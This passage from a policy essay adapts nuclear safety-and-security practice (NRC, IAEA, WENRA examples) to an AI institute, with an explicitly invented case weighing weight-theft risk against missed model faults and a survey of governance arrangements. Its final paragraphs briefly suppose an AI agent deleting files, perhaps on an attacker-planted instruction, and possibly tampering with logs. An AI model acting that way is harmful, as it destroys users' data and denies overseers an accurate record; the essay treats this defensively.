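The NRC plans to shorten the rule but keep its basic requirement, which is one indication of the rule's value. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal the NRC published in June, would remove section 73.58 and put a more general duty elsewhere in the security rules. Operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes so as to prevent or reduce harm to safety or security. The agency says the present text is too detailed for a regulation and belongs in guidance.

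The full package of changes would save the industry and the NRC an estimated $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how future savings are valued. It relaxes many other requirements, including the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. Although the NRC was looking for requirements to cut, it evidently still thinks the duty to review changes is worth keeping, which is the regulator's opinion and not a measurement of results.

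The proposal was probably not yet in force by late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

An AI body could copy the model of a short binding duty with detailed guidance. It would do well to put one detail, telling staff about a conflict, in the duty itself, because researchers who do not know that a security change is coming cannot explain how it would affect their work.

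### An invented AI case

This example and its figures are invented. A national AI institute holds the weights of an unreleased model and logs of what the model did during tests. Forty employees can open both, including all 12 alignment researchers. After a criminal tricks one employee into revealing a password, the head of security proposes limiting access to ten people, three of them alignment researchers. This would give a thief fewer accounts to attack, but nine researchers would lose the material they use to find out whether the model misbehaves and why.

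Both teams fill in the same form.

| | Security team | Alignment team |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over the next year | Theft of the weights | Missing a serious fault in the model |
| With access as it is now | 4 percent | 10 percent |
| With access limited to ten people | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Evidence | Login records and the stolen password | Faults that only the ninth or tenth reader noticed in earlier logs |
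| Compromise it could accept | Wider access to logs, with passwords and network details removed | Fewer people with the weights, if they run experiments for the others |

The last row suggests a third option, in which only 10 people can open the weights but all 12 alignment researchers can still read the edited logs. The teams estimate that this would leave a 1.2 percent chance of theft, because the logs might help a thief a little, and a 12 percent chance of missing a fault. They agree to count the harm from a theft as 1,000 and from a missed fault as 500.

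| Option | Expected harm from theft | Expected harm from a missed fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave access as it is | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Limit weights and logs to ten people | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Limit only the weights | 12 | 60 | 72 |

The third option has the lowest total. The figure of 1,000 for a theft is little more than a guess, so the institute tries other values. If the remaining figures are right, the third option is still the best for any value between about 360 and 45,000, so the teams do not need to agree on exactly how bad a theft would be. They also compare the worst credible loss under each option, but this does not change the ranking because a theft and a missed fault are both possible under every option.

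A deputy director who manages neither team makes the decision. Either head can appeal to the director within five working days. If the head of security believes an attack is under way, they can cut off access immediately for up to three days, and the normal review follows. This copies the nuclear practice of agreeing in advance what staff may do when there is no time to consult.

The institute records the options, both forms, the decision, the reasons and any disagreement. It also records what each team has promised. Security staff will edit new logs within two days, and the three researchers with access to the weights will spend one day a week running experiments for their colleagues. The deputy director will review the decision after three months, or sooner if requests for experiments wait more than two weeks.

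The record also helps the institute see the combined effect of restrictions, which no single review would reveal. Ten restrictions might each be reasonable, yet together leave the alignment team unable to do its job. If the institute adds up the research hours lost to each one, the deputy director can consider the total when someone proposes an eleventh.

Both teams have a reason to exaggerate, and the form does not prevent that. The deputy director can ask for evidence and compare earlier estimates with what happened. The comparison works better for the alignment team's estimates than for the security team's, because the institute will find faults in models fairly often but may go years without an attempted theft.

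### Which arrangement fits which failure?

A review settles one clash at a time, so it cannot stop a gradual shift of people or money from one task to the other. Five other arrangements deal with wider failures.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | One task takes the other's money | Shared staff and computers remain unprotected |
| Separate heads with a right of appeal | Leaders from one field favour it | Appeals delay decisions |
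| Published figures for each task | Nobody notices that one task is shrinking | Staff may favour work that is easy to count |
| An officer who sorts information | Secrecy hides a safety lesson, or openness helps an attacker | One person can become a bottleneck |
| Two bodies with a duty to consult | One task gives a body a reason to distort the other | Duplicate staff and slower access to information |

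Separate budgets are the most direct protection against crowding out, but something other than money may be scarce, as boats were for the Coast Guard. An AI institute would also need to reserve computing time and the hours of its best testers. It could let security staff borrow from the alignment reserve after an attack if they recorded what they borrowed and set a date for returning it.

Separate heads make it harder for one discipline to dominate. The 2024 IAEA experts wanted safety and security staff to have similar positions, salaries and chances of promotion, since a head with a junior title may lose most disputes. Hungary's nuclear regulator can issue a licence only if every relevant section consents. This protects the weaker section more than a right of appeal would, but it also lets any section block a decision. A right of appeal is probably better for AI, where a dangerous model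 may already be in use and doing nothing is also risky.

Publishing figures takes little effort, and without them a body may not be able to tell what effect a merger has had, as happened at FEMA. The 2010 advisers also suggested separate indicators for safety and security, so that managers could tell whether either was getting worse. An AI body should publish the staff, hours and computing time spent on each task before it publishes counts of results, because counts favour work that is easy to measure.

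An information officer would deal with cases like the American B.5.b order, where secrecy hid a safety lesson. WENRA's regulators recommend a process for identifying and protecting sensitive information. The 2024 experts suggested judging information by whether it would help someone who wants to do harm, not by which department it came from. They also wanted safety and security staff to make these decisions together, so an AI body's officer should hear from both before deciding. Each secret could have an expiry date, after which the officer would have to justify keeping it secret.

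Having two bodies makes most sense where the conflict of interest is severe, for example if the security body also gathers intelligence and might want to keep a flaw secret. The 2024 experts recommended that such bodies meet regularly, at both leadership and staff level, and jointly sign guidance on handling shared problems. The case of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission suggests that a duty to consult is not enough without a right to information.

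Most joint bodies could reasonably start by publishing figures and appointing separate heads for safety and security. Both steps are cheap, and after a year or two the body could tell from the figures whether one task needed a protected budget.

### Small staffs and slow decisions

Reviews can take up much of a small body's time. Suppose an institute of 20 people makes 20 changes a week, and each change takes one safety specialist and one security specialist half a day each to review. The reviews would take 20 working days a week, or a fifth of all staff time. If both specialists spent ten minutes on a checklist for each change and sent only two changes a week to a full review, the total would be about three working days. This depends on the checklist picking out the right changes, because the specialists would no longer look closely at the other 18.

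A very small body cannot give every role to a different person. It could combine the information officer with another post, or borrow a reviewer from a university or another agency. But the person who settles disputes should have no other role, because a head of security who also decides appeals has little reason to rule against the security team. Some cross-training would also help. The 2024 experts wanted all staff to have basic training in both fields, and suggested moving people between them so that neither becomes isolated.

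Exercises are also expensive. The NRC describes full-scale mock attacks as the most resource-intensive part of a plant's programme for testing its guards. Its 2026 proposal would require each guard to take part in one every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year. An AI institute could run most of its exercises as tabletop discussions and save full-scale exercises for the emergency it is most concerned about.

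Appeals and joint decisions also cause delay, which can do harm. If an institute takes six weeks to decide whether to warn the public about a faulty model, people will keep using it in the meantime. Deadlines help, but the body also needs to decide what happens when one passes without a decision. For a proposed restriction on access, the existing rules might stay in place. For a warning about a model that is already harming people, it would be safer to publish automatically unless the director blocks the warning and records why.

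### When the cause is unclear

Some incidents need a response before anyone knows whether the cause was an accident or an attack. WENRA's regulators want nuclear plants to treat events as "cause agnostic" until they have confirmed what started them. In an AI body, this would mean calling in the safety and security teams together at the start, under one person in charge. They would first stop the harm, for instance by disconnecting an agent that was deleting files, and later work out whether it had misread an instruction or followed one that an attacker had planted.

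Responding to an incident can destroy evidence that investigators need. At a nuclear plant, containing a release may disturb a crime scene, and the 2024 experts put safety first while asking responders to preserve what evidence they can. AI staff often have an easier choice, because they can copy the logs before they restart a system. They should do this even when the cause looks obvious, since a first guess can be wrong. They should also keep the copies where the agent cannot reach them, in case the agent caused the incident.
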